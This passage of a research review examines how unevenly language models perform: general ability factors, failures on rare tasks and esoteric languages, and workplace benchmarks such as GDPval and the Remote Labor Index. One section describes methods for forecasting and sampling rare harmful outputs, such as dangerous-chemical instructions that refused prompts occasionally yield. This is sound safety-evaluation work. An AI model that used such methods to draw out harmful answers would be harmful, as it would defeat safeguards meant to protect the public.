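The dominant factor disappears in the second row of the table, where Kearns changed only the scale of the scores. Adding size after that made almost no difference. The table is therefore better evidence that the number of large factors depends on the units of the scores than that the general factor is really size.

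His model also predicted scores on held-out tasks with a lower average error (1.16) than a method based on principal components (1.47), but the difference could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.64).

Even if the general factor turned out to be size, that wouldn't show which of Burnham's two worlds is the real one. Greater size might improve one ability that every task requires, or it might let a model learn more separate skills. In the first case, a larger model should also do better on untested tasks, but in the second it would do so only if its training had included something relevant.

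### Subjects far from the general direction

One general factor can describe most domains well and a few badly. In *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for such exceptions in 4,272 open models' answers to 13,232 questions from 56 of the subjects in MMLU, an exam-style benchmark.

They estimated each model's ability in each subject and then found the general ability that was closest, on average, to all 56 subject abilities. The distance between a subject ability and the general ability is √(1 − *r*²), where *r* is the correlation between them. The distance is 0 when the two match perfectly and 1 when they are unrelated.

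| Subject | Distance from general ability | Rank correlation with general ability |
|---|---|---|
| Professional psychology | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| Professional law | 0.080 | 0.993 |
| High school physics | 0.426 | 0.906 |
| Abstract algebra | 0.535 | 0.847 |
| Global facts | 0.572 | 0.697 |
| College mathematics | 0.749 | 0.442 |

The median distance was 0.106, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.994. Forty-five subjects had distances below 0.2, and the other eleven were above 0.25. Seven of those eleven were in mathematics, statistics or physics. So a general score is enough to rank these models in psychology or law, but the subject's own score is a better guide for college mathematics.

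The 45 subjects look close partly because the method pulls the estimate for each subject towards the general one to reduce noise. But the raw scores were also closely related, with a median correlation of 0.916 between pairs of subjects. Some of the distant subjects may look distant because they were too hard. Half of the models whose size is known are small, with around 7 billion parameters, and when models mostly guess, their scores contain little information about any ability.

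Xie and colleagues also tested what happened when they assumed that each model had the same ability in all 56 subjects. Most of the overall ranking hardly changed, but 271 models fell by more than 1,000 places, and their median rank went from 234 to 1,399. These models had done particularly well on questions whose results did not fit a single ranking by ability, in subjects such as professional law and elementary mathematics.

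In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) compared several explanations of how more than 4,000 open models answered questions from six benchmarks. One general ability predicted held-out answers with an AUROC of 0.90, and adding a separate ability for each benchmark raised this to 0.95. Six separate abilities with no general one also reached 0.95, though they explained the correlations between questions less well. A general score therefore adds little to predictions of a model's answers on a benchmark it has already taken. It would be most useful for predicting results on new benchmarks, but this comparison didn't test that.

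These large samples are less varied than one might expect from their size. About 98% of the models in the study by Xie and colleagues are community-made versions of a fairly small set of base models. Thousands of closely related models can show precisely how that group varies, but they reveal little about how models from different developers would differ.

For 2,589 of the questions, or 19.6%, Xie and colleagues estimated that a model with higher general ability was no more likely to answer correctly. Models got 17.1% of these questions right on average, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, and models with higher general ability tended to do slightly worse on them. Some of these questions may have wrong answer keys. Others may be fair but have a tempting wrong answer, and a higher general score would be no reason to expect fewer failures on those.

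## Whether models fail more often on rare tasks

Researchers have tested whether models handle rare tasks as well as common ones. If they did, leaving rare tasks out of a test would do little harm.

"Rare" can mean rare in use or rare in the text that developers train models on. The two often go together, but a company's own file format may be used every day at work and appear nowhere on the public web. Most experiments vary rarity in training text, since that is what affects learning. Studies often use incompatible definitions and measures, according to the survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), so their results are hard to combine.

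### Facts that appear in few documents

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted the training documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer. For a question about Dante's birthplace, they counted documents that name both Dante and Florence. The 176-billion-parameter model BLOOM correctly answered about 25% of trivia questions that had around 10 matching documents, and over 55% of those that had around 10,000. The counts are rough. In a sample of 300 documents, 33% contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained some relevant information.

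Questions about rare facts might simply be harder, so the researchers made two checks. In one, they looked at human accuracy on a second set of questions and found that people did best on the rare facts. But these people had the relevant text in front of them, so the check shows only that the questions weren't harder to understand.

In the other, stronger check, Kandpal and colleagues trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters, then retrained it without the documents relevant to a selection of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents, but hardly changed on those with few, which the first model had already answered badly. The questions were the same both times, so their difficulty can't explain the fall. A little of the fall may be because the second model had about 30% less training text and was slightly worse overall.

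Accuracy on rare facts rose with model size, but slowly. The researchers estimated that matching human accuracy on rare questions would take over 10^18 parameters, more than five million times as many as BLOOM-176B, by extending the trend for the BLOOM models. That estimate assumes that only size changes, and developers have since changed much else.

### Common and rare versions of one task

A model can't work out a birthplace it has never read about, but it might apply a skill learned on common tasks to rare ones. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) tested this with pairs of tasks that require the same steps.

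One of their tasks was to decode a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. Decoding works the same way for all 25 possible shifts, but online text mostly uses shifts of 1, 3 (which Julius Caesar used) and 13 (a convention on message boards). The researchers gave GPT-4 100 sentences to decode at each shift, told it which shift to use and showed it an example. GPT-4 scored at least 50% on the three common shifts and below 3% on the other 22.

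| Task | Common version | GPT-4 | Rare version | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decode a cipher | Shift of 3 | 76% | Shift of 2 | 2% |
| Form a word from a list of words | Take first letters | 76% | Take second letters | 3% |
| Sort words | Alphabetical order | 80% | Reverse order | 32% |
| Encode a sentence | Pig Latin | 39% | Pig Latin with an invented ending | 13% |
| Calculate | Multiply by 9/5, add 32 | 33% | Multiply by 7/5, add 31 | 0% |

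The common calculation converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, so GPT-4 may have remembered some of the answers. Sorting provides a useful control. Alphabetical order appears in online text about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order, but ascending and descending order for numbers appear about equally often. GPT-4 sorted numbers correctly 82% of the time in ascending order and 80% in descending order, so sorting in reverse wasn't the problem.

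GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3 than with a shift of 13, even though 13 was the most common shift in the web text that McCoy and colleagues searched. They suggest that GPT-4's training data may have contained a different mix of documents.

### What changed with reasoning models

A year later, in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of these tests on o1-preview, an early model that OpenAI trained to reason at length before answering. The gap between common and rare versions almost disappeared. On the letter task, o1-preview scored 100% with first letters and 99.9% with second letters.

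Scores that close to 100% could hide a remaining difference, so the researchers made two of the tasks harder. When all the words began with *i*, o1-preview again sorted them substantially better in alphabetical order than in reverse. On ciphers, it did equally well with shifts of 13 and 12 when the hidden message was an ordinary sentence, but better with 13 when the message was an unlikely string of words. It also produced far more reasoning text for the rare versions of the cipher and letter tasks than for the common ones, even where its accuracy was the same. In the other three pairs, both versions led to nearly the same amount of reasoning text.

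Unusual content lowered accuracy even on a familiar task. In the cipher test, o1-preview decoded 92% of the most probable messages and 47% of the least probable.

Writing out the steps seems to account for part of the improvement. In an example from *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025), GPT-4o decoded a cipher correctly after listing every letter substitution, but gave a wrong answer when it encoded a message without listing them. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) reports that prompts with a written strategy helped most with the less common shifts, possibly because they explained how to continue from Z back to A. With these prompts, Llama 3.1 405B improved but GPT-4o got worse.

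### Rare programming languages

*EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tested newer models on 80 short programming problems. The best models solved all 80 in both Python and JavaScript. The models also had to write the same programs in five esoteric languages, invented as curiosities and rarely used. No model solved more than 11.2% of the problems in any of these languages, even with the language's documentation in the prompt. Adding three solved examples raised scores by only 0.8 percentage points on average.

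Rarity can't be the only reason, because these languages are also hard by design. Brainfuck has eight commands, and a Whitespace program contains only spaces, tabs and line breaks. The scores don't follow the amount of public code either. The table shows how many projects on GitHub, a code-sharing site, are labelled with each language, and Python has 684,596.

| Language | Projects on GitHub | GPT-5.4, best of five prompting methods | GPT-5.4 as a coding agent |
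|---|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | 2,028 | 6.2% | 98.8% |
| Whitespace | 125 | 0% | 100% |
| Befunge-98 | 86 | 11.2% | 100% |
| Unlambda | 25 | 1.2% | Not tested |
| Shakespeare | 11 | 2.5% | 100% |

The last column comes from Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026), *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*. They used the same problems, model and reasoning setting, but let the model edit files and run its programs any number of times before submitting up to three answers. It solved nearly all the problems, after failing nearly all of them in the earlier tests, where it could revise a program at most five times.

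Other agents did much worse. Across the four languages, Kimi K2.5 averaged 11.3%, Claude Haiku 4.5 24.7% and Claude Opus 4.6 86.9%. On SWE-bench Verified, which uses bugs from Python projects, all six agents in the study scored between 73.0% and 79.6%, and Kimi K2.5 scored higher than Haiku 4.5. An organisation that used that benchmark to choose between them would not have learned how differently they handle an unfamiliar language.

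The strongest agents often wrote Python programs that generated Brainfuck code instead of writing Brainfuck themselves, which turned a rare task into a common one. When Sharma and colleagues prohibited this, GPT-5.4 fell from 79 of 80 Brainfuck problems solved to 29, and Opus 4.6 fell from 64 to 27. GPT-5.4's lower score is still 36%, far above the 6.2% in the earlier tests, so being able to run and correct programs freely probably helped as well.

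Describing the trick to weaker agents made little difference. When they were given Python helper code that was based on the stronger agents' work but contained no solutions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 12 Brainfuck problems solved to 64 and GPT-5.4 mini from 5 to 53, but Haiku 4.5 went only from 4 to 7.

### Looking up rare facts

Search tools can help models with rare facts, much as a Python program helped them with Brainfuck. When Kandpal and colleagues gave models the paragraph that contained the answer, accuracy was higher for rare facts than for common ones. A simple keyword search also helped most on the rare facts.

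However, a model can't use a document that its search tool doesn't find, and search tools can also do worse on rare subjects. Many now compare numerical representations of texts instead of matching words. *With Argus Eyes* (2026) cites evidence that these tools work mainly for people and things that were common in their training data, and do much worse than keyword search on simple questions about rarer ones.

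Answers about rare facts are also harder to grade. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) introduces 1,094 questions about obscure facts on which sources may disagree. A test that accepts only one answer could mark a reasonable reply as wrong. Users may also miss real mistakes, because models often give fluent false answers about rare topics instead of expressing uncertainty.

### Altered and newly written problems

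Testers can also make a familiar problem unfamiliar by changing its surface details. For example, scrambling the wording in PlanBench lowered GPT-5's score but not LAMA's.

*FreqBLiMP* (2026) tests models on the same grammar rules with increasingly rare words. On one rule about which noun a word like "herself" can refer to, the average accuracy of six models fell from 90.5% with common words to 72.6% with the rarest. On a rule about when to use "that" instead of words like "what", it only fell from 80.6% to 80.4%. Some rare-word sentences were ambiguous, which may explain part of the larger drop, but rarity doesn't lower accuracy by the same amount on every rule.

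Newly written questions can be used to test whether models have memorised the old ones. Sharma and Chopra cite a 2024 study in which some models did up to 8% worse on a fresh set of school mathematics problems than on the well-known set it imitated. They also cite a finding that reordering the options in a multiple-choice exam can reduce accuracy by up to 13%. Both effects are small compared with the collapse in performance on esoteric languages. The models kept most of their measured skill on new mathematics questions of the same type, so whether a question is new matters less than how much it differs from familiar ones. Gans's model of gaps between known points also predicts this.

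### Competing explanations

Models might fail on rare tasks because they lacked training examples, because their training rewarded only answers a program can check, or because the tasks are harder for everyone.

The cleanest evidence that models fail on rare tasks because they have seen too few examples comes from *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026). The study mixed examples of two artificial tasks into ordinary training text at chosen frequencies, then trained models with between 4 million and 4 billion parameters. Only the larger models learned the tasks when examples were rare. Each task was equally difficult at every frequency, so only the number of examples could explain why a model learned it at one frequency and not at another. These models are tiny by current standards, though, and the result suggests that larger models can learn a task from rarer examples.

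The effect of frequency can also fade during training. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) follows a model with 32 billion parameters as it learns to pick the larger or smaller of two things. At the earliest checkpoint, the model mostly chose whichever name was more common in the training text in 15 of 18 versions of the task. These included eight of the nine versions where the task was to pick the smaller thing, for which the more common name is usually the wrong answer. Later in training, other patterns largely replaced this one.

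The explanation based on rewards is that developers train reasoning models by rewarding correct answers, which is easiest when a program can check them. If ease of checking matters, models should improve on rare tasks with checkable answers and lag on equally rare tasks without them. The results for o1-preview fit the first half of that prediction, since ciphers, sorting and arithmetic are all easy to check, but they don't test the second half. The results for esoteric languages can't separate the explanations either, because these languages lack training text and developers have no commercial reason to train models on them. A decisive experiment would compare checkable and uncheckable tasks that are equally rare, which none of these studies did.

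The cipher results and the retraining experiment show that difficulty for people can't be the whole explanation, but it may still matter a great deal in ordinary use. An unusual tax question may be rare because the situation is complicated, and an accountant might get it wrong too. A higher failure rate on rare requests in a usage log would therefore reflect both rarity and difficulty, and the controlled experiments don't measure how much each contributes.

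### Progress into the long tail

Some observers read the same history more optimistically, arguing that AI progress has consisted largely of making rarer and rarer tasks reliable. GPT-4 succeeded 3% of the time at forming words from second letters, while o1-preview hardly ever failed. Scores on Whitespace rose from 0% to 100% once GPT-5.4 could run its own code.

Developers also work on the tail directly. *SearchArt* (2026) describes how researchers build practice tasks for search agents around obscure people and things, so that the agents have to search instead of answering from memory. The tasks require several linked facts, so the researchers choose obscure subjects that still have enough connections to others. This probably leaves out the most isolated subjects, about which least is known.

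Models can keep mastering rarer tasks and still fail mostly on rare ones. Suppose there are a million types of task, and the second most common comes up half as often as the first, the third comes up a third as often as the first, and so on. Suppose also that a model masters the types in order, starting with the most common, and that it always succeeds on the types it has mastered and always fails on the rest.

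| Types mastered | Share of all requests handled correctly |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 52% |
| 10,000 | 68% |
| 100,000 | 84% |
| 1,000,000 | 100% |

Each tenfold expansion adds 16 points, all from rarer tasks. At every stage before the last, the model fails only on tasks that are rarer than any it succeeds on. When it reaches 84%, it still always fails on 900,000 task types, each of which accounts for at most about one request in 1.4 million.

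### What a test without failures can rule out

Testers who want to know whether a model is reliable on one type of task may try it many times and see no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. With 300 trials and a failure rate of 1%, this is

0.99^300 ≈ 0.05.

If a model completes 300 trials without a failure, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is still about 1%, which would mean 10,000 failures a day at a million requests a day. The upper limit after *n* trials without a failure is roughly 3/*n*, so ruling out a rate above 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 such trials, and ruling out a rate above 1 in a million takes about three million.

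This limit applies only to the mix of tasks the testers sampled, and 300 trials drawn from all requests would probably miss any given rare type of task.

### Estimating rarer failures by extrapolation

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict failures too rare to appear in a test. Most of their work concerns harmful answers, such as instructions for making a dangerous chemical. A prompt that a model refuses every time a tester tries it may still have a small probability of producing such an answer. Researchers can calculate the probability of a specific answer from the probabilities the model gives to each successive piece of text, without waiting for the answer to appear.

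The method estimates how this probability rises among the most dangerous prompts. If *p* is the probability exceeded by one prompt in *n*, the researchers assume that, for large *n*,

−ln(−ln *p*) = *c* + *d* ln *n*.

They find *c* and *d* from the ten most dangerous prompts in the test, then extend the line to larger values of *n*. Along this line, the logarithm of *p* shrinks towards zero by the same proportion with each tenfold increase in *n*. Suppose one prompt in 100 has a probability of at least 10^−4, and one in 1,000 has at least 10^−3. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from −4 to −3. Another such step gives 10^−2.25, or 0.6%, for one prompt in 10,000, and the next gives 10^−1.69, or about 2%, for one in 100,000.

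The researchers tested this on requests concerning 19 dangerous substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, compared with a factor of about 250 for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the test prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when the researchers used 900 prompts to predict 90,000. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, and a low forecast gives false reassurance.

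In a smaller test closer to real use, the researchers sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku. They correctly predicted in 75% of cases whether the worst prompt would produce harmful instructions more than half the time.

These forecasts assume that the test prompts come from the same source as the later ones, and that the pattern among the most dangerous prompts in a small test continues as the number of prompts grows. Jones and colleagues checked the forecasts over at most a thousandfold increase in the number of prompts, and did not test users who adapt their prompts. For the long tail, the second assumption is the weak point. If a model fails completely on one unusual type of request and the test includes nothing like it, the ten worst test prompts give no information about that failure.

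Other methods estimate how often a rare failure happens without extending a trend. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) samples from a deliberately unsafe version of a model, which produces harmful answers more often, and then corrects for the difference. Suppose the original model gives a certain harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts and the unsafe version gives it once in ten. In 500 attempts, the original would usually not give that answer at all, while the unsafe version would give it about 50 times. Each of those 50 counts as 0.001 of a failure, because the original is a thousand times less likely to give that answer, so the estimate is 50 × 0.001 / 500 = 1 in 10,000.

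*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) samples from the original model instead of training a second one, and periodically shifts effort towards unfinished answers that look more likely to end in failure. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) aims to estimate probabilities from 1 in 100,000 down to 1 in a billion by splitting the path to a failure into stages. If an attempt has a 1 in 100 chance of getting through each of three successive stages, the overall probability of failure is 0.01³, or 1 in a million, and each step is common enough to measure. According to the same paper, an earlier method that searches for inputs that trigger the failure often finds none for the rarest targets, and so gives an estimate of zero.

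All these methods require researchers to specify the failure in advance and recognise it automatically. That is feasible when the failure is providing a forbidden recipe, but recognising a wrong answer to an obscure question requires someone to know the right answer first.

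## How uneven performance is across real work, and whether the gaps are closing

A model's weaknesses matter to people only when their work includes tasks the model does badly. Three large studies have had people judge models' work across many occupations. The latest headline figures range from 16% to 74%, mainly because the researchers sampled very different kinds of work.

### Thousands of tasks from American jobs

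The broadest of the three is *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), from MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The researchers started with the 18,786 tasks in O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. They asked GPT-4 which of these a language model could speed up by at least 10%, and kept the 62.6% that met this threshold. GPT-5 then wrote examples of these tasks, each about 150 words long and containing all the necessary information. The July 2026 version covers 6,648 tasks and 12,078 examples.

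Five models, out of a pool of 41 released between June 2023 and August 2025, answered each example in up to 700 words. A worker with at least six months' experience in the occupation confirmed that the example was realistic and rated the five answers from 1 to 9, as a manager might. The researchers didn't tell the workers that AI had written the answers. A 7 means the answer is just good enough to use without edits, an 8 means it matches an average worker's, and a 9 means it is better than that.

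Of the 60,845 ratings, 60.0% were at least 7, 49.7% were at least 8 and 27.0% were 9. The pool includes small and old models, so the best models do better than these overall figures. On tasks that take people about an hour and a half, the leading models' success rate (the share of ratings that were at least 7) rose from about 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to over 70% in the third quarter of 2025.

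O\*NET sorts occupations into 22 job families, and the success rate varied between them. These are seven of the 22.

| Job family | Ratings | Average human time, hours | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installation, maintenance and repair | 920 | 5.1 | 69.0% |
| Healthcare support | 1,060 | 1.3 | 68.0% |
| Office and administrative support | 5,680 | 3.2 | 63.9% |
| Teaching and libraries | 6,050 | 7.5 | 61.0% |
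| Management | 6,510 | 16.8 | 56.0% |
| Computing and mathematics | 5,755 | 20.2 | 55.6% |
| Legal | 600 | 10.1 | 49.8% |

Across all 22 families, the standard deviation is only about 5.5 points, compared with 30 for Model A. Some of that 5.5-point spread is chance. The legal figure comes from 120 examples, and its standard error could be as high as 4.6 points if the five answers to an example tend to succeed or fail together. The raters also differ between families, so if legal workers are stricter than repair workers, legal answers will score lower even when they are just as good.

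Mertens and colleagues released a preliminary version in April 2026, and some of its results changed as they collected more data.

| | April | July |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Over 3,000 | 6,648 |
| Ratings | Over 17,000 | 60,845 |
| Lowest and highest job family | 47% and 73% | 49.8% and 69.0% |
| Fall in log-odds of success when a task is ten times longer | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| The same fall in the steepest job family | 0.93 | 0.39 |
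| Forecast success rate on most tasks | 80% to 95% by 2029 | 88% to 97% by 2030 |

The gap between the highest and lowest families shrank from 26 points to 19, so part of the unevenness in the April version was probably noise.

### Abrupt and gradual progress

The study's title refers to two ways that AI could take over tasks. In a "crashing wave", models go quickly from nearly always failing to nearly always succeeding on a narrow set of tasks. In a "rising tide", they improve by similar amounts on a wide range of tasks. To tell the two apart, Mertens and colleagues plotted success against how long a task takes people, using the formula

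ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *α* + *β* log₁₀ *T*,

where *p* is the chance of success and *T* is the task's length in minutes. The slope *β* shows how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. They estimated *α* at 1.02 and *β* at −0.27, which gives a 63% chance of success for a one-hour task, 57% for ten hours and 50% for 100 hours. When they applied the same analysis to METR's data on software and research tasks, the slope was −1.08.

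To see why the slope matters, suppose a model succeeds on half of one-hour tasks, and its successor's log-odds of success are higher by 1 at every task length.

| Task length | Success with a slope of −1.08 | Gain, in points | Success with a slope of −0.27 | Gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 75% → 89% | 14 | 57% → 78% | 21 |
| 1 hour | 50% → 73% | 23 | 50% → 73% | 23 |
| 10 hours | 25% → 48% | 23 | 43% → 67% | 24 |
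| 100 hours | 10% → 24% | 14 | 37% → 61% | 24 |

With the steeper slope, gains are largest on tasks that the model completes about half the time, while with the flatter one they are nearly the same on all tasks. The workplace data fit the flatter pattern. Leading models from 2025 succeeded more often than earlier ones at every task length, and the slope hardly changed (−0.28 compared with −0.27). Most job families also improved by similar amounts.

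Mertens and colleagues considered several reasons why their slope is so much flatter than METR's. METR's set includes very short tasks, but removing the shortest only changed its slope to −0.99. Errors in the workers' time estimates could flatten the curve, but a typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to explain the whole difference. The researchers think the kind of task is a more likely explanation, because METR's tasks mostly have definite right answers and much office work doesn't.

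The task descriptions could also have made the curve flatter. A job that takes a week may be hard because someone has to find the information, keep track of files and revise the work after comments. A 150-word description that supplies every fact removes much of that difficulty. Mertens and colleagues point out that the 700-word limit on answers should have hurt long tasks most and made the curve steeper. That is a fair point, but it doesn't account for the difficulty the descriptions removed.

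A flat curve means that task length is a poor guide to where models fail. In this study, length explained almost none of the variation in success (a pseudo-R² of about 0.005). Models may still perform unevenly on tasks of the same length. As with the rare tasks discussed earlier, a 60% success rate on ten-hour tasks doesn't show whether models do equally well on all of them.

### The effect of screening out tasks

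All these results concern tasks that GPT-4 classified as ones a language model could help with, which excluded 37.4% of the O\*NET list. If models would fail on all the excluded tasks, and the tasks tested so far are representative of those that were kept, the average success rate across the whole list would be 0.626 × 60% ≈ 38%, about 22 points below the published average.

The screening also makes performance look more even than it is, because it removes the tasks on which a language model would score near zero. The result for repair workers, the highest-scoring job family, excludes purely physical work such as replacing a pump. If the study had included that work, repair workers might well have been among the lowest-scoring families.

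GPT-5 then checked that each example needed only a text answer and no outside material. This ruled out tasks that involve opening files, using software or going back and forth with a client. So the study supports a rising tide for work that a model can attempt from a written description, but it can't show whether performance drops sharply on other work. Murray's *How will AI automation hit* quotes Mertens as warning that the success rates don't measure what share of tasks people can or should automate today.

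### GDPval and the Remote Labor Index

In the other two studies, models had to produce finished work instead of short answers. OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. The occupations come from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Within each sector, the benchmark includes the occupations with the highest total wages among those whose tasks are at least 60% digital. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks based on their own work, and a task takes an expert about seven hours on average. Other experts then compared a model's work with a professional's, without being told which was which, and judged which was better or whether they were equal.

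These comparisons use the 220 tasks that OpenAI has published, and five per occupation is too few to map performance by occupation. If a model has a 74% chance of success on each task, the standard error over five tasks is about 20 percentage points. Patwardhan and colleagues also left out physical work, proprietary software, communication between people and anything that relies heavily on unwritten knowledge.

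*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI on 240 projects, most of which the researchers bought from freelancers who had already completed them for clients. The projects take people 29 hours on average (the median is 11.5). Half cost under $200, but a few cost over $10,000. To try to sample the long tail, the researchers also gathered 40 projects that were outside the freelance platform's usual categories or came from work they found online. A project counts as automated if evaluators think that the AI's work is at least as good as the freelancer's and that a reasonable client would accept it.

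The evaluators agreed with each other more than 94% of the time, but this is weaker evidence of careful grading than it sounds. When only 2.5% of projects pass, two evaluators who each passed 2.5% of projects at random would agree about 95% of the time.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Typical output | Documents, spreadsheets, slides | 3D models, designs, video, audio |
| Average human time | 7 hours | 29 hours |
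| Best score in the original paper, 2025 | 47.6% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 2.5% |
| Best score in February 2026 | 74% (GPT-5.2 Pro) | 4.2% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| Best score in July 2026 | No comparable figure | 15.8% (Claude Fable 5) |

The GDPval score for February 2026 is from Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*. The latest scores on the Remote Labor Index are from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, which also gives 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. (The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives Fable 5 16.1%.)

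The same model can also perform very differently on different kinds of work. GPT-5.2 scored 71% on GDPval at its highest reasoning setting and 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index. The average, about 37%, doesn't describe its performance on either.

### Why the two scores are so far apart

The projects in the Remote Labor Index take people four times as long, but length is probably not the main reason for the low scores. When the Center for AI Safety grouped the projects by how long they took people, models did no worse on the longer ones. For example, current models can't transcribe music, which is quick for a skilled person, but they can finish some digital art or coding that would take a person hours. The best model succeeded on only 38 of 240 projects, so the Center could have missed a modest effect of length.

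Brand and Burnham compare a third benchmark, APEX-Agents, which has tasks from investment banking, consulting and corporate law. The tasks take people only two hours, yet the best score in February was 30%, compared with 74% on GDPval. Experts had designed the tasks to be hard for models and placed them among irrelevant files.

The type of output explains more. The Remote Labor Index excludes work that evaluators can't inspect in a browser, such as back-end programming, so its projects lean towards design and video. Models are generally weaker at these than at text. GDPval shows the same weakness on a smaller scale. More than half of the PDFs that GPT-5 produced contained stray black squares, and 86% of its slide files had serious formatting errors. Prompting the model to check its work removed the black squares, cut the share of faulty slide files to 64% and raised its success rate by five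 percentage points.

Like the five-step job discussed earlier, a freelance project fails if one important part is wrong. In one project, the client wanted a floor plan and realistic images of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture, but it had used an image generator, and the 3D model that should have produced the picture was crude and untextured.

Another explanation, from Windfall Trust's *Brief #1*, is that GDPval's detailed instructions make its tasks easier, whereas freelancers' clients leave much unsaid. This probably matters less than the type of output, because Mazeika and colleagues checked that each freelance project's brief and files contained enough information to finish it, and Brand and Burnham describe both benchmarks as providing everything a model needs. But the explanation does apply when we compare either benchmark with ordinary jobs, which come with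 less complete instructions. Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did worse on GDPval when they received less context.

The testing conditions have affected the scores too. Early tests on the Remote Labor Index gave models an hour and little useful software. The July tests allowed up to 24 hours, provided more than 30 professional applications and added a second AI agent that criticised the work until it approved the result or the project reached its spending limit. That limit was $50 for most models and $150 for Fable 5. We therefore can't credit the whole rise from 4.2% to 15.8% to better models. Better conditions don't guarantee a high score, though. Claude Opus 4.5 had a longer time limit and more software than the first models tested, and scored 4%.

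Newer models have since attempted GDPval's public tasks. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra needed an average of 24 turns per task, while Claude Opus 5 needed 60. But the Artificial Analysis version of the benchmark uses an AI judge to compare models with each other, according to Brand and Burnham, so it doesn't show how they compare with professionals. When the Center for AI Safety tested an AI judge on the Remote Labor Index, the judge ranked models in nearly the right order, but it passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators passed 6.3%. Catching the fake bathroom picture, for example, would have required opening the 3D file and looking at it.

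GDPval covers only digital tasks that someone can specify fully in advance, and the Remote Labor Index covers only freelance projects that evaluators can look at or listen to, so neither benchmark measures the share of all work that AI can do. Together, they show that performance is much more uneven across computer work than the MIT study's job families suggest.

### Time horizons in different domains

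In METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, published in July 2025, researchers tried to put several domains on one scale by estimating a time horizon for each. They used existing scores from nine benchmarks and the formula

*p* = *c* + (1 − *c*) × σ(*β* log₂(*h* / *t*)).

Here *h* is the model's 50% time horizon, *t* is the time the task takes a person, *c* is the chance of guessing correctly and σ is the logistic function. The slope *β* is now positive and gives the change in log-odds for each doubling of task length, not each tenfold increase.

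Many leaderboards give only an overall score, which isn't enough to find both *h* and *β*. In those cases METR assumed that *β* was 0.6, the average for its own software tasks, and looked for the *h* that would reproduce the score. The resulting estimate can be badly wrong when the score is very high or low. Suppose every task on a benchmark takes people 20 minutes and nobody can guess the answers.

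| Score | Time horizon if *β* is 0.6 | Time horizon if *β* is 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | 10 minutes | 5 minutes |
| 50% | 20 minutes | 20 minutes |
| 95% | 10 hours | 300 hours |

The human times were rough too. METR's Thomas Kwa timed himself on 28 questions for one set of contest mathematics problems, and for a programming benchmark he used times he remembered from practising for job interviews.

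With those reservations, METR found horizons of between 50 and more than 200 minutes in science questions, contest mathematics and software, doubling every two to six months. Horizons in visual computer use, where a model operates websites and applications, were 40 to 100 times shorter, or one to two and a half minutes against a software horizon of 100 minutes. They were growing at a similar rate, about two years behind. Inaccurate mouse clicks may have been part of the problem. On OSWorld, one of the two computer-use benchmarks, the original researchers found them in over 75% of a sample of failures.

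Self-driving improved much more slowly, with a doubling time of about 20 months. METR calculated this from how far Teslas travelled before the driver had to take over, using reports collected by owners and tracking apps. Owners may switch the system on only where they trust it, and METR thinks Waymo was probably far ahead of Tesla.

The video results didn't give a usable horizon, because a video's length is only weakly related to how hard questions about it are. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly for videos under two minutes and 67.4% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. At that rate, its success would fall below 50% only for videos longer than about 1,000 minutes. People can also skip through a video to find the answer, so its length doesn't measure human effort.

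METR treats a time horizon as meaningless for a benchmark if the slope *β* is below 0.25 for more than half of the models. In the same units, the slope in the MIT study is about 0.27 / 3.32 = 0.08, and even the steepest job family reaches only 0.12. The Center for AI Safety likewise concluded that time horizons don't fit the Remote Labor Index. Time horizons therefore work for software and mathematics but not for the two samples of work where we most need a common scale.

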